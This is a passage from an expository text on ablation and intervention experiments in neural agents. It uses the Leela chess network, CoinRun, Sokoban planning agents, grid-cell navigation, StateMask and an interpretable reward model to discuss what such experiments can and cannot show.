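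One attention head, in layer 12, seemed to carry this information to where Leela used it. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information flows from the first square to the second. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in this head was the one from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

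The swap inserts false information and the zeroed weight blocks true information, yet both implicate the same square. Together they are good evidence for the use claim that Leela relies on information about its move after next in many of these puzzles. The comparison with the other 4,095 weights is less decisive than it looks, because some of those weights may make the correct move more likely and others less likely. Removing them all at once would then show little effect even if several mattered.

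The comparison also depends on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by taking a piece that Leela has sacrificed. When the two squares differ, the result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in those positions.

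Claiming that the single weight is necessary would go too far. In most puzzles, removing it had an effect smaller than 1.5 in log odds, and even a fall of 1.5 need not change the move. If Leela gives the winning move a probability of 90%, that fall lowers it to 67%, and Leela still plays the move.

The claim that these parts of the network look ahead rests partly on a more specific test. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. They left the link to its starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose winning line continued beyond the third move. Blocking the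 heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, had little effect. This is close to what Hu and colleagues recommend, since the hypothesis predicts which interventions should matter and which should not. The result supports look-ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

The study used only puzzles that Leela solves, because when Leela fails, nobody knows which line of play to look for inside the network. But solved puzzles can't show whether the same look-ahead also occurs when Leela plays the wrong move.

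### A winning move that the network does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such failures in the same network by reading out the move it would prefer after each layer. To get the reading after layer 9, for instance, they zeroed everything the later layers would add and passed the result to the output stage. Each reading therefore comes from ablating all the later layers.

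Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the complete network preferred another. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the complete network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could evidently handle the rest of the line.

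Look-ahead was present in the forgotten puzzles too. Removing the same attention weight lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of these puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it did more damage than removing the other 4,095 weights. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In one puzzle, removing the weight reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, but the network would have played a different move either way. A researcher who counted only changes from a winning move to a losing one would have found no effect and might have concluded that look-ahead was absent.

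Because every reading is itself an ablation, Sandmann and colleagues could also test what happens when two parts are missing. They took forgotten puzzles in which the swaps showed look-ahead and in which the winning move was still on top just before the last layer:

| Look-ahead weight | Last layer | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Wrong |
| Removed | Intact | Wrong, often with even lower odds for the winning move |
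| Intact | Removed | Winning |
| Removed | Removed | No longer the winning move in 29.9% of cases |

The bottom row gives stronger evidence than the change in log odds because it shows cases where the weight determines which move ranks first. The row also limits the claim, since in the other 70.1% of cases the winning move still ranked first without the weight, so other parts of the network must also have supported that move.

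Removing the last layer in this way restores behaviour that an intact part suppresses, much as a second lesion does in the Sprague effect. The layer still improves Leela's play overall, although it harms it in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the readings, the network without its last layer was rated 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the complete network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer's feed-forward step, which further narrows down where the suppression occurs.

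They propose that later layers favour safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. They analysed the layers using the scoring terms of another chess engine, Stockfish, and found that later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then calculated a direction in the network's activity that would reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats, and added it in layer 13. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

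Sandmann and colleagues had chosen the strength and the layer on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, a sound precaution. On that set, the agent with the change newly solved 519 puzzles and no longer solved 129. As a control, they applied the same procedure to 50 random directions, which helped much less.

The 71.7% is strong evidence that this direction can control the outcome, but weaker evidence that a preference for safety caused the failures. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to recover. Chess puzzles often have aggressive solutions, so a general push towards aggression should help whether or not the network has suppressed the solution. The push was also large, about half the length of the layer's typical activity. The readings on either side of the last layer are better evidence that an override occurs, though they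 don't explain it.

Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it would have put an average of 93.1% of the training target on the winning move, so training on these positions would generally have rewarded that move rather than the quiet ones. The network was most likely never trained on these positions and applied a preference for quiet moves that works well in ordinary games.

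A component can therefore matter causally without determining behaviour. The claim that Leela uses look-ahead to assign probabilities holds in both sets of puzzles, but look-ahead does not decide what Leela plays in 8,648 puzzles. Testing only the puzzles it solves would not have shown this. Checking failures as well as successes would also be useful for other agents in which researchers have reported planning, such as those that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

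### Editing the agent and editing the game

In a game, researchers can compare an internal edit to the agent with a change to the game itself, which is rarely possible for a language model or a brain. They can hide or move an object, which changes everything the agent perceives about it, and then see how closely an internal edit reproduces the result. If the internal edit has a weaker effect, the agent probably gets some of its information about the object by another route.

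Mini and colleagues used this comparison to show that the maze agent had more cheese-tracking channels than the eleven they had picked by eye. They also tried to use those eleven to steer the agent to chosen squares. In channel 55, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at the target square, and the agent often went there.

They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route, so that long and short routes would be comparable. In small mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all the squares. Editing all eleven channels raised it only to 0.695, and putting real cheese on the square worked better than either.

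Swapping the channels changed 40% of the agent's decisions when the cheese was elsewhere and 11% when it was in the same place. These figures need a similar comparison, in this case with how many decisions change when the real cheese is moved. Some decisions wouldn't change even if the channels were the agent's only source of information about the cheese, because the old and new locations lie in the same direction or because the agent is heading for the corner regardless. The channels would account for most of the cheese's influence if moving the real cheese changed 50% of decisions, but less than half if it changed 90%.

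Mini and colleagues also found that adding and subtracting the same direction can lead to opposite conclusions. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the network's activity made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a second direction from two versions of a maze whose top-right corners were at different heights. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. A researcher who tried only subtraction would conclude that the agent doesn't use the second direction, while one who tried only addition might call it the agent's corner goal. Together, the results support the narrower claim that the direction is enough to push the agent towards the corner, but the agent can head there without it.

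A study of an agent that plays CoinRun made a more precise comparison with the game. The agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin while avoiding enemies, which move, and buzzsaws, which are stationary spinning blades. It chooses each action from a single frame and has no memory. The researchers looked for features that influenced the agent's value estimate in the third of its five convolutional layers. They found one that responded to buzzsaws and another that responded to enemies moving left.

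To remove a feature with direction *v*, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / (vᵀv).

This deletes whatever part of the activity lies along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The edit is a zero ablation built permanently into the weights. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded which hazard ended each failed attempt:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
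|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The bottom row shows the results when the agent gets no visual information about buzzsaws. Its buzzsaw failures rise by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raises them by 12.39, or 39% of that amount. The effect claim is beyond doubt, and the use claim is strong because the added failures came from the predicted hazard. But the agent can still avoid many buzzsaws without the feature, so a necessity claim would be false. Further editing raised that share to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered, and the researchers concluded that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

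### Separate hazards, shared avoidance

The two CoinRun edits also form a double dissociation within one network. For buzzsaws, the first edit raised the failure rate by 12.39 points and the second lowered it by 0.01. For enemies moving left, the first edit made no difference and the second raised the rate by 4.53 points. This meets the stricter crossover condition, because each edit did more damage than the other on one hazard. A general loss of skill couldn't produce this result, and neither could a change in overall caution, since a less cautious agent should hit more of both hazards.

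The results still don't show that the agent has separate mechanisms for *avoiding* the two hazards. After detecting either one, it may use the same later circuits to decide when to jump. This is like Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different places. The edits support the function claim that, at this layer, the agent detects buzzsaws and left-moving enemies partly through different features.

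The researchers said that their edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but one number in the table seems to contradict this. After they removed the feature for enemies moving left, failures caused by enemies moving *right* rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, far more than sampling error would explain over 10,000 levels. They note that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. Recording each enemy's direction in the seconds before a collision would test this.

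The failure rates for different hazards are also not fully independent. An agent that dies on a buzzsaw never meets the enemies further along, so heavy damage to one ability can make the others look better than they are. This may partly explain why enemies caused fewer failures when the buzzsaws were invisible. The distortion should be small at a failure rate of 13%.

### Grid-like units and random units

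The two CoinRun edits act as controls for each other. Researchers with only one group of units to test need another comparison, such as removing the same number of other units. A navigation agent inspired by the brain's grid cells shows how much the choice of comparison can matter.

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire at places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. According to one theory, animals use them to work out the direct route to a remembered place. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track its position from its speed and turns. About a quarter of the units in one of its layers developed grid-like activity.

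They then built this network into an agent that had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it stored the layer's activity as a "goal code". The game then moved the agent to a random place, and it had to find its way back. The part of the agent that chose actions received both the goal code and the layer's current activity.

To test the grid-like units, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the goal code, which has 256 units in all, and measured the average score over 100 episodes:

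| Silenced units | Average score |
|---|---|
| The most grid-like quarter | 126.1 |
| A random quarter | 152.5 |
| 64 units with several patches of activity but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

The third group is a particularly good control because grid-like units are active in several separate places, and their loss might have mattered for that reason alone. Removing the patchy units did no more damage than removing random ones, so something else about the most grid-like units made their loss worse.

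The difference is modest, at 0.38 standard deviations. The supplement gives a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.42, but this is too narrow for 100 episodes in each condition. The formula it cites gives about 0.10 to 0.66. This wider interval still excludes zero, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. An agent with its full goal code averaged 289 in this arena. If that is a fair baseline, most of the damage comes from losing *any* quarter of the code, and losing the grid-like units in particular adds comparatively little.

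It may not be a fair baseline, because Banino and colleagues had to train the lesioned networks with incomplete goal codes. They suggest that the networks learned to tolerate missing units, which would explain the small deficit. If so, the deficit is as ambiguous as the recovery of an agent retrained after an ablation.

A swap gave clearer evidence about the goal code as a whole. When Banino and colleagues replaced the stored code with one from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there. This supports the function claim that the code specifies a destination. But the swap replaced all the units together, so it doesn't show what the grid-like ones contribute. The main evidence about their function is that an observer could decode the distance to the goal less accurately from the agent's activity after a grid-like lesion than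 after a random one (correlations of 0.38 and 0.45). The lesions therefore support the use claim that the agent relies somewhat more on its most grid-like units than on others, but they offer only limited support for the theory that it computes routes from a grid.

### Redundancy or spare capacity

Sometimes researchers remove a large part of an agent and nothing happens. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, found a striking example in agents that controlled simple simulated machines. The policy networks had 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. The researchers set blocks of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, moving the block along the layer ten units at a time and varying its size from 5% to 90% of the layer. Removing 30% of a layer gave these results:

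| Task | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it | Most blocks lowered the score | Nearly all blocks lowered it sharply |
| Balance a pole that starts upright on a cart | No block had an effect | Nearly all blocks lowered it sharply |
| Swing a pendulum upright, with no cart | Most blocks lowered the score | Few blocks lowered it much |

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. Losing first-layer units impairs the pendulum task but not balancing, and losing second-layer units does roughly the reverse, which resembles a double dissociation between layers. But each task apparently had its own network, and the networks may have come to depend on different layers because they started from different random weights. Attributing the difference to the tasks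 would require training several networks on each task or, preferably, one network on all three.

Removing 120 of the balancing agent's 400 first-layer units did not affect its ability to do the task. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network may have had spare units that contributed nothing to the task, or that other units may have represented the same information. Engineers who want to shrink a network need to know which is true, because they can delete all the spare units together but must keep enough of the redundant ones to preserve the information.

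The 29 overlapping blocks covered every unit in the first layer, and removing any one of them did not make the agent fail. If the agent had balanced the pole with a few indispensable units while the rest were spare, removing a block that contained an indispensable unit would have made it fail. The units can't all have been spare either, because information about the pole has to pass through the first layer to reach the output. Spare capacity alone therefore can't explain the result. Either the remaining units must have been able to do the work of the missing ones, or the task must be easy enough that the agent scores just as well with less accurate control.

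Removing larger blocks of units makes the case for redundancy stronger. Meyes and colleagues report that removing up to half of the first layer generally did not affect balancing. If this was true of both the first 200 units and the last 200, then two groups with no units in common could each support the behaviour. With all 400 removed, the network would give the same output whatever the pole did, and the pole would presumably fall. This would be the same kind of redundancy as in the two-unit system.

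Some units may also be spare. Recording their activity would help to find them, since a spare unit may stay silent or constant while the agent balances the pole, whereas a redundant one should vary with the pole's movement. But a unit that varies could still be spare if later layers ignore it, so recordings can't replace removing units together. Removing random groups as well as neighbouring blocks would also be useful, because the order of units in such a layer has no meaning and a block is only one arbitrary sample.

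The networks use layer normalisation, which might explain some of the difference between layers. In the usual arrangement, it would rescale the second layer's input after the loss of first-layer units, but not the output after the loss of second-layer units. Part of the first layer's robustness could then come from rescaling, as some self-repair in language models does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pendulum agent was more sensitive to losing units in its first layer than in its second.

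Redundancy was also uneven. In the task that combined swinging and balancing, the agent usually coped with losing 20 first-layer units but failed when it lost units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289. An average over all blocks of that size would have hidden both failures. Other removals *raised* the score, which Meyes and colleagues take as a sign that some units compete with others, which would be a case of interference. But with dozens of blocks tested, the highest scores may be due to chance, so those blocks need retesting on new episodes.

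In the two failing agents, the surviving units' activity also had an unusual relationship to the agent's actions. Meyes and colleagues conclude that successful control depends on the normal relationship. But an agent that drops its pole spends the rest of the episode observing a fallen or spinning one, so its units would respond differently even if the ablation had left them working normally. The change in activity could therefore be a result of the failure. To check, researchers can record what the intact agent observed and feed the same observations to the ablated network. Any difference in activity between the two networks must then come from the ablation.

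The same question about redundancy applies to the maze agent's eleven channels. Mini and colleagues call its goal representation redundant because so many channels track the cheese. But channels that carry the same information might each supply a small share of the signal, so that losing any one does a little damage, or a few might be enough, so that losing any one does none. To tell which, one could swap the channels one at a time and then all together, and check whether the joint effect on the probability of each move is much larger than the sum of the single effects.

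## Removing memories and decisions during an agent's episode

A game-playing agent acts dozens or hundreds of times in an episode, and each action affects what it observes next. Researchers can erase part of the agent's memory, held in its hidden state, which removes stored information without changing the game. They can also replace an action the agent chose with a different one. This leaves its memory and weights intact but moves the game into a state the agent did not choose.

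Either way, the agent receives a new observation at the next step and can respond to it. If a researcher makes it step left instead of right, it can see where it is and walk back. Unlike self-repair in language models, this recovery happens through the environment and takes several steps.

Rare errors can also accumulate. Suppose an ablation causes an irreversible mistake on 1% of steps, independently of what happened before. The agent gets through 30 steps without such a mistake 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), and through 100 steps only 37% of the time. An ablation that has little effect on any single decision can therefore ruin long games. Changing many decisions may do little harm if the agent can correct them. Mistakes may also cause further mistakes by taking the agent into environment states it rarely met in training.

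### A memory for planned moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and makes the level unsolvable. The whole board is visible at every step and nothing happens by chance. A Sokoban agent therefore doesn't need memory to know where things are, unlike the maze agent, which sees only part of its maze. The Sokoban agent can use memory only to avoid working out the solution again.

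In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move. It solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels within 120 steps, compared with 59.4% for a network without memory. A probe on the hidden state could predict the direction of a box's future moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

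The network improves its plan as it goes. Making it wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. It also gains time on its own by walking in circles early in a level, and making it wait first removed about 75% of these circles.

Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the agent recover from interference. In one nearly empty level, they edited the hidden state during the first four steps to make the agent push a box along a route they had chosen. When they stopped editing, the agent switched to a simpler route from the box's new position. It may have replanned from the current board. But the researchers had edited the hidden state only at the box's current square, and they suspect that information at other squares still contradicted the edit.

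### Erasing what a channel remembers

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the same network's hidden state. They labelled 59 of them path channels, because these are active at squares where a box or the agent will later move in some direction. Of the other 37, eight represent the next action, eight mostly mark the targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

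If the path channels store the plan, the network should do worse when they can't carry information from one step to the next. In a blunt test of this, the researchers overwrote the whole hidden state with its average value early in every step, and the network solved no levels. It may have failed because it had to restart its plan at every move and never finished one. But the averages may also have created off-distribution activations that the later computation couldn't handle.

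They tested the path channels with a gentler method, which they call single-step cache ablation. Let *a* be the values of the channels under test and *b* the values of all the others. Normally, the tested channels update from their own last values, the other channels and the observation *o*:

a(t+1) = g(a(t), b(t), o(t)).

For the ablation, the researchers set the tested channels' last values to zero and ran the same update:

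a*(t+1) = g(0, b(t), o(t)).

The network then continued with a* in place of a. The tested channels still contained whatever the network could work out in one step from the board and the other channels, but nothing they had stored themselves. Because the network computes a* from the level it is playing, a* should be closer to normal activity than a fixed zero or average.

| Channels ablated | Fall in solve rate | Levels still solved |
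|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% | about 69% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | about 32% |

(The falls are relative to the intact network's solve rate. The last column applies them to the 76.6% from the earlier study.)

Removing the random subset of 37 path channels still did about four times as much damage as removing the 37 other channels, so the number removed doesn't explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by when they were active, not by how much harm their removal caused, so the difference doesn't come from picking the most damaging ones either. This is strong evidence for the use claim that the network relies on information the path channels carry over from earlier steps.

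However, the groups match only in their number of channels, so ablating the path channels could still disturb the network more, for instance if they are more active than the others. The researchers ran the ablation on only one network, although they found similar channels in four others.

The network still solves about a third of the levels without the stored plan, so it would be too strong to call the plan necessary. The network that never had a memory does better, solving 59.4%. The two networks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that memory is much less important for playing the game than it is for this network, which learned to depend on it.

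The 10.5% fall is harder to explain, but it certainly doesn't mean that the 37 other channels are unimportant. When the researchers edited the channels that represent the next action, the agent's move changed as intended about 99% of the time. The cache ablation does little harm to these channels because the network can recompute their contents at each step. The ablation measures how much the network depends on the information a channel carries over from earlier steps, which may be much less than how much it depends on the channel itself.

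Some of the 21 unlabelled channels may store part of the plan, which would explain why the solve rate fell at all. Taufeeque and colleagues also allow that the non-path channels hold some lasting information used to select moves. Alternatively, the recomputed values may be slightly unnatural and occasionally cause a mistake. These mistakes could be very rare, since one fatal mistake every 270 steps would lower the solve rate by 10.5% in levels that take 30 steps. Ablating the next-action, target and unlabelled channels separately would narrow down the cause.

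By the same calculation, a fatal mistake on about 3% of steps would explain the 57.6% fall. But the agent may also have run out of time, since without a stored plan it might walk in circles until it reached the 120-step limit. Researchers could check by raising the limit and counting how often the agent made a level unsolvable. They could also make the ablated agent wait before its first move. Waiting helps the intact network, but it should hardly help one whose path channels can't build up a plan while it waits.

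### Giving the agent a different plan

The cache ablation shows that the network needs the stored information, but a lower solve rate is weak evidence of what that information represents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) tested this in a similar Sokoban agent by changing the agent's plan and predicting where it would go.

The researchers used probes to find directions in the agent's memory that represent its plan for each square. One set represents how the agent will next step onto the square, and another represents how it will next push a box off it. Both sets include a direction for "never". They then designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the "never" direction at squares along the short route, and added the direction for moving along the long route at its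 start.

An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits added random directions of similar size. The experiment used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: plan edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
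| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is a more specific test than a fall in the solve rate, because an edit that only damaged the agent would often stop it from solving the level. Yet random edits also sent the agent along the long route about 30% of the time. Their success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five sets of random directions, so some of them must have worked quite often. With only two routes available, any edit that steers the agent away from the short one may send it along the long one. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing result, since random edits there almost never worked.

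The edits support the function claim that these parts of the memory represent where the agent and the boxes will go, which the ablation can't support alone. The edits don't show how much the agent normally depends on those parts, because adding false information is different from removing true information. The two experiments therefore complement each other, although Bush and colleagues trained their own agent and edited directions found by probes, not whole channels.

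Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, which gave the agent less chance to return to the short route. The agent in the nearly empty level did return to it once the editing stopped. If a researcher edits a plan only once and the agent still takes its usual route, the agent may have followed the edited plan briefly and then replanned. The researcher could not tell this from the final route alone.

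### Randomising decisions

Researchers can also test an agent's decisions without looking inside its network. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, called a mask, that uses the environment state at each step to either keep the agent's chosen action or replace it with a random one. The mask is trained to keep the agent's return, its total reward for the episode, as close as possible to normal while randomising at least a minimum share of the actions. The method classes the steps where the mask keeps the agent's action as critical.

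In *Pong*, for example, the mask randomises the agent's moves while the ball is moving towards the opponent, when they make little difference, and leaves them unchanged when the ball approaches the agent. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the original agents' by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most.

To check the ratings, Cheng and colleagues replayed a game up to the stretch that the mask rated most critical, randomised the actions during that stretch, and then let the agent finish the game. They compared the change in return with the length of the stretch, and StateMask scored higher than the rival methods in every game. Because the agent plays on afterwards, a decision that matters at the time but that the agent can easily correct will count as unimportant.

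Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the method. Their mask tries to maximise the agent's return plus a small bonus α for every action it randomises:

score = return + α × (number of randomised actions).

This version assumes that a random action is never better on average than following the trained agent. The researchers used the ratings to improve agents that had stopped learning, by restarting some of their training episodes from states rated critical. In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 with random restart points. In Hopper, a simulated robot task, the choice of restart points made no clear difference (3,664 against 3,649, with standard deviations of 21 and 39). The driving result is good evidence that the ratings can identify useful places to practise, but only indirect evidence about which decisions the original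 agent's success depended on.

### Two chances to collect a key

Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door, and opening the door gives a return of 1. The agent passes the key at two moments, A and B. It normally collects the key at A, but if it misses the key there, it notices that it has no key and collects it at B. Assume a random action always misses the key, and the mask receives a bonus of 0.1 for each action it randomises.

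| Randomised moments | Return | Return plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.2 |

The best mask randomises only one of the two moments, and either choice works equally well. One training run might therefore end with A rated critical and B unimportant, and another with the reverse. This is the same redundancy as in the two-unit system, with moments in place of units.

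The mask still gives a better result than randomising one moment at a time, which would lead a researcher to conclude that neither matters. It correctly shows that the agent needs at least one of its two chances. But this is a finding about sufficiency, meaning that the decisions the mask leaves alone are enough to preserve the return when the others are random. Cheng and colleagues describe RICE's critical states in terms of "their necessity for achieving good outcomes", which would be wrong here because neither moment is necessary on its own.

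The rating can also be wrong about a particular game. Suppose the mask has learned to randomise A and leave B alone, and the agent always reached B without the key during the mask's training. In an ordinary game, the agent collects the key at A and still has it when it reaches B, which never happened in that training. The mask may still rate B as critical, although nothing the agent does there affects whether it has the key.

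The follow-up test might not expose this mistake. Randomising A or B alone leaves the return at 1. The return falls only if the randomised stretch is long enough to include both. A better check would be to train several masks from different random starts, find steps whose ratings differ between masks, and randomise those steps together.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may also overlook helpful and harmful decisions that offset each other. If randomising one decision lowers the return by a point and randomising another raises it by a point, randomising both leaves the return unchanged, and the mask may rate both as unimportant. RICE's score would favour randomising only the harmful decision, but this case can break the assumption that random actions are never better on average.

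### Return, success and the next move

How large an intervention's effect appears depends on what researchers measure. In the Sokoban experiments, the agent lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. Suppose an intact agent finishes a level in 30 steps, for a return of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An intervention could have any of these results:

| Result | Next action | Level solved | Return |
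|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one wrong step and walks back | Changed | Yes | 10.8 |
| It walks in circles for 60 extra steps | Changed | Yes | 5 |
| It immediately traps a box but places the other three | Changed | No | −9 |
| It moves normally at first, then traps a box 20 steps later | Unchanged | No | −9 |

Checking whether the next action changes is the most direct way to measure what a component is doing at that moment, because the agent has had no time to recover. But this measure doesn't distinguish a harmless detour from a trapped box, and it misses damage to a plan that the agent will need only later. It can also miss an influence on the current decision, as in the chess puzzles where look-ahead changed a move's probability but not the move chosen.

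The solve rate shows whether the damage affected the agent's final success. It includes any recovery, so it can't distinguish an agent that never needed a component from one that made mistakes without it and corrected them. It also counts a solution in 30 steps the same as one in 90.

The delay does lower the return, but by how much depends on how the designers weighted speed against success. Percentage changes in return can be especially misleading, because a return of zero has no special meaning in a game like Sokoban. Halfway through its training, Taufeeque and colleagues' network without a memory solved 50% of the medium-difficulty levels and had an average return of −0.64. A trivial delay could change a return so close to zero by a very large percentage.

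These measures can even rank components differently. Editing the next-action channels in the Sokoban network changed its next move more reliably than editing the path channels did (about 99% versus 88%). In the cache ablation, which was scored on whole levels, the path channels mattered far more. The interventions also differed, but the results are compatible because the next-action channels determine the agent's current move, while the path channels store its plan for later moves.

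To measure recovery, researchers can save the environment state and the agent's hidden state, then run the game from that point with no intervention, with an intervention at a single step, and with an intervention at every step. If the single intervention changes the next action but the agent still solves the level, researchers can use its moves to see when it returned to its original route or found another. If only the continuous intervention makes the agent fail, either it can recover from one disturbance but not from a constant one, or small errors have built up. Counting the irreversible mistakes in each run would help distinguish these explanations.

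## Removing features from reward models and value signals

An agent that takes a wrong step can sometimes go back, so the damage from an ablation depends on what happens afterward. A reward model processes an answer once and returns one number, so it has no later step in which to correct an error. In some reward models, researchers can calculate the effect of an ablation without running the ablation.

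### A score that is a weighted sum

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model of this kind, called SARM. They cut off the upper half of a Llama 3 language model and attached a sparse autoencoder, which takes in the model's activity at the end of an answer and allows only about 0.3% of its features to be active at once. The score is a weighted sum:

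r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature *i* and wᵢ is a weight learned from comparisons between answers.

Nothing comes after the sum, so setting feature *i* to zero changes the score by exactly −wᵢzᵢ. No later component can compensate, and removing two features always changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. (This assumes that the researcher removes the feature after the model has picked its most active ones. If it disappears earlier, the next most active feature takes its place and adds its own contribution.)

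The ablation therefore only recovers the weight. It confirms that the score relies on the feature, which the formula already guaranteed, but doesn't show what produced zᵢ. Much of the learning in SARM changed how zᵢ is produced, because Zhang and colleagues trained all the layers below the autoencoder on comparisons while keeping the autoencoder itself fixed.

The features' names are also uncertain. GPT-4o, a language model, named each feature after reading some of the text that activated it. It linked feature 60427, which has a positive weight, to ethical considerations. One of the three published examples for this feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Removing the feature will lower the score by the same amount whether it responds mostly to polite endings or to ethics.

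Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust the model's preferences. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers on one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant *c*, and rescored the answers in another benchmark. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed for all other answers. Because the change in each score is (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's original weight and zᵢ is its activation, the experiment mainly shows which answers activate the feature. Reading the activations directly would have shown that too. The other answers included both the rejected answers to safety questions and all the answers to other questions, so a rise in the scores of those rejected answers could be hard to see. Such a rise would offset some of the intended change in preferences.

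### The same change to both scores

For a weighted sum, the margin between two scores, which determines the preference, is

r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ(zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)).

Removing feature *i* changes the margin between answers A and B by −wᵢ(zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and zᵢ is its activity. The change is zero if the feature is equally active in both answers. Suppose a model has three features: politeness (weight 1), correctness (weight 2) and length (weight 0.5). Their activities are 3, 1 and 2 in answer A and 3, 0 and 3 in answer B. Removing politeness leaves the margin unchanged because its activity is 3 in both answers.

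| Feature removed | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Politeness | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Correctness | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Length | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |

Removing politeness halves A's score, the largest effect on A in the table, but does not change the preference. Removing correctness lowers A's score by less but reverses the preference. A researcher who ranked features by the drop in average score would rank politeness first.

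Zero and mean ablation also give the same margin in these models. Their scores differ by wᵢ times the feature's average activity, but this difference is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The choice between them matters when researchers ablate neurons deeper in the network, because the outputs of later layers depend on the replacement value.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* describes ablations of neurons selected for helpfulness only, harmlessness only, or both. This design can test for a double dissociation if researchers measure how often each ablated model picks the right answer from a pair, not just whether its average scores fall.

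### Length and detail

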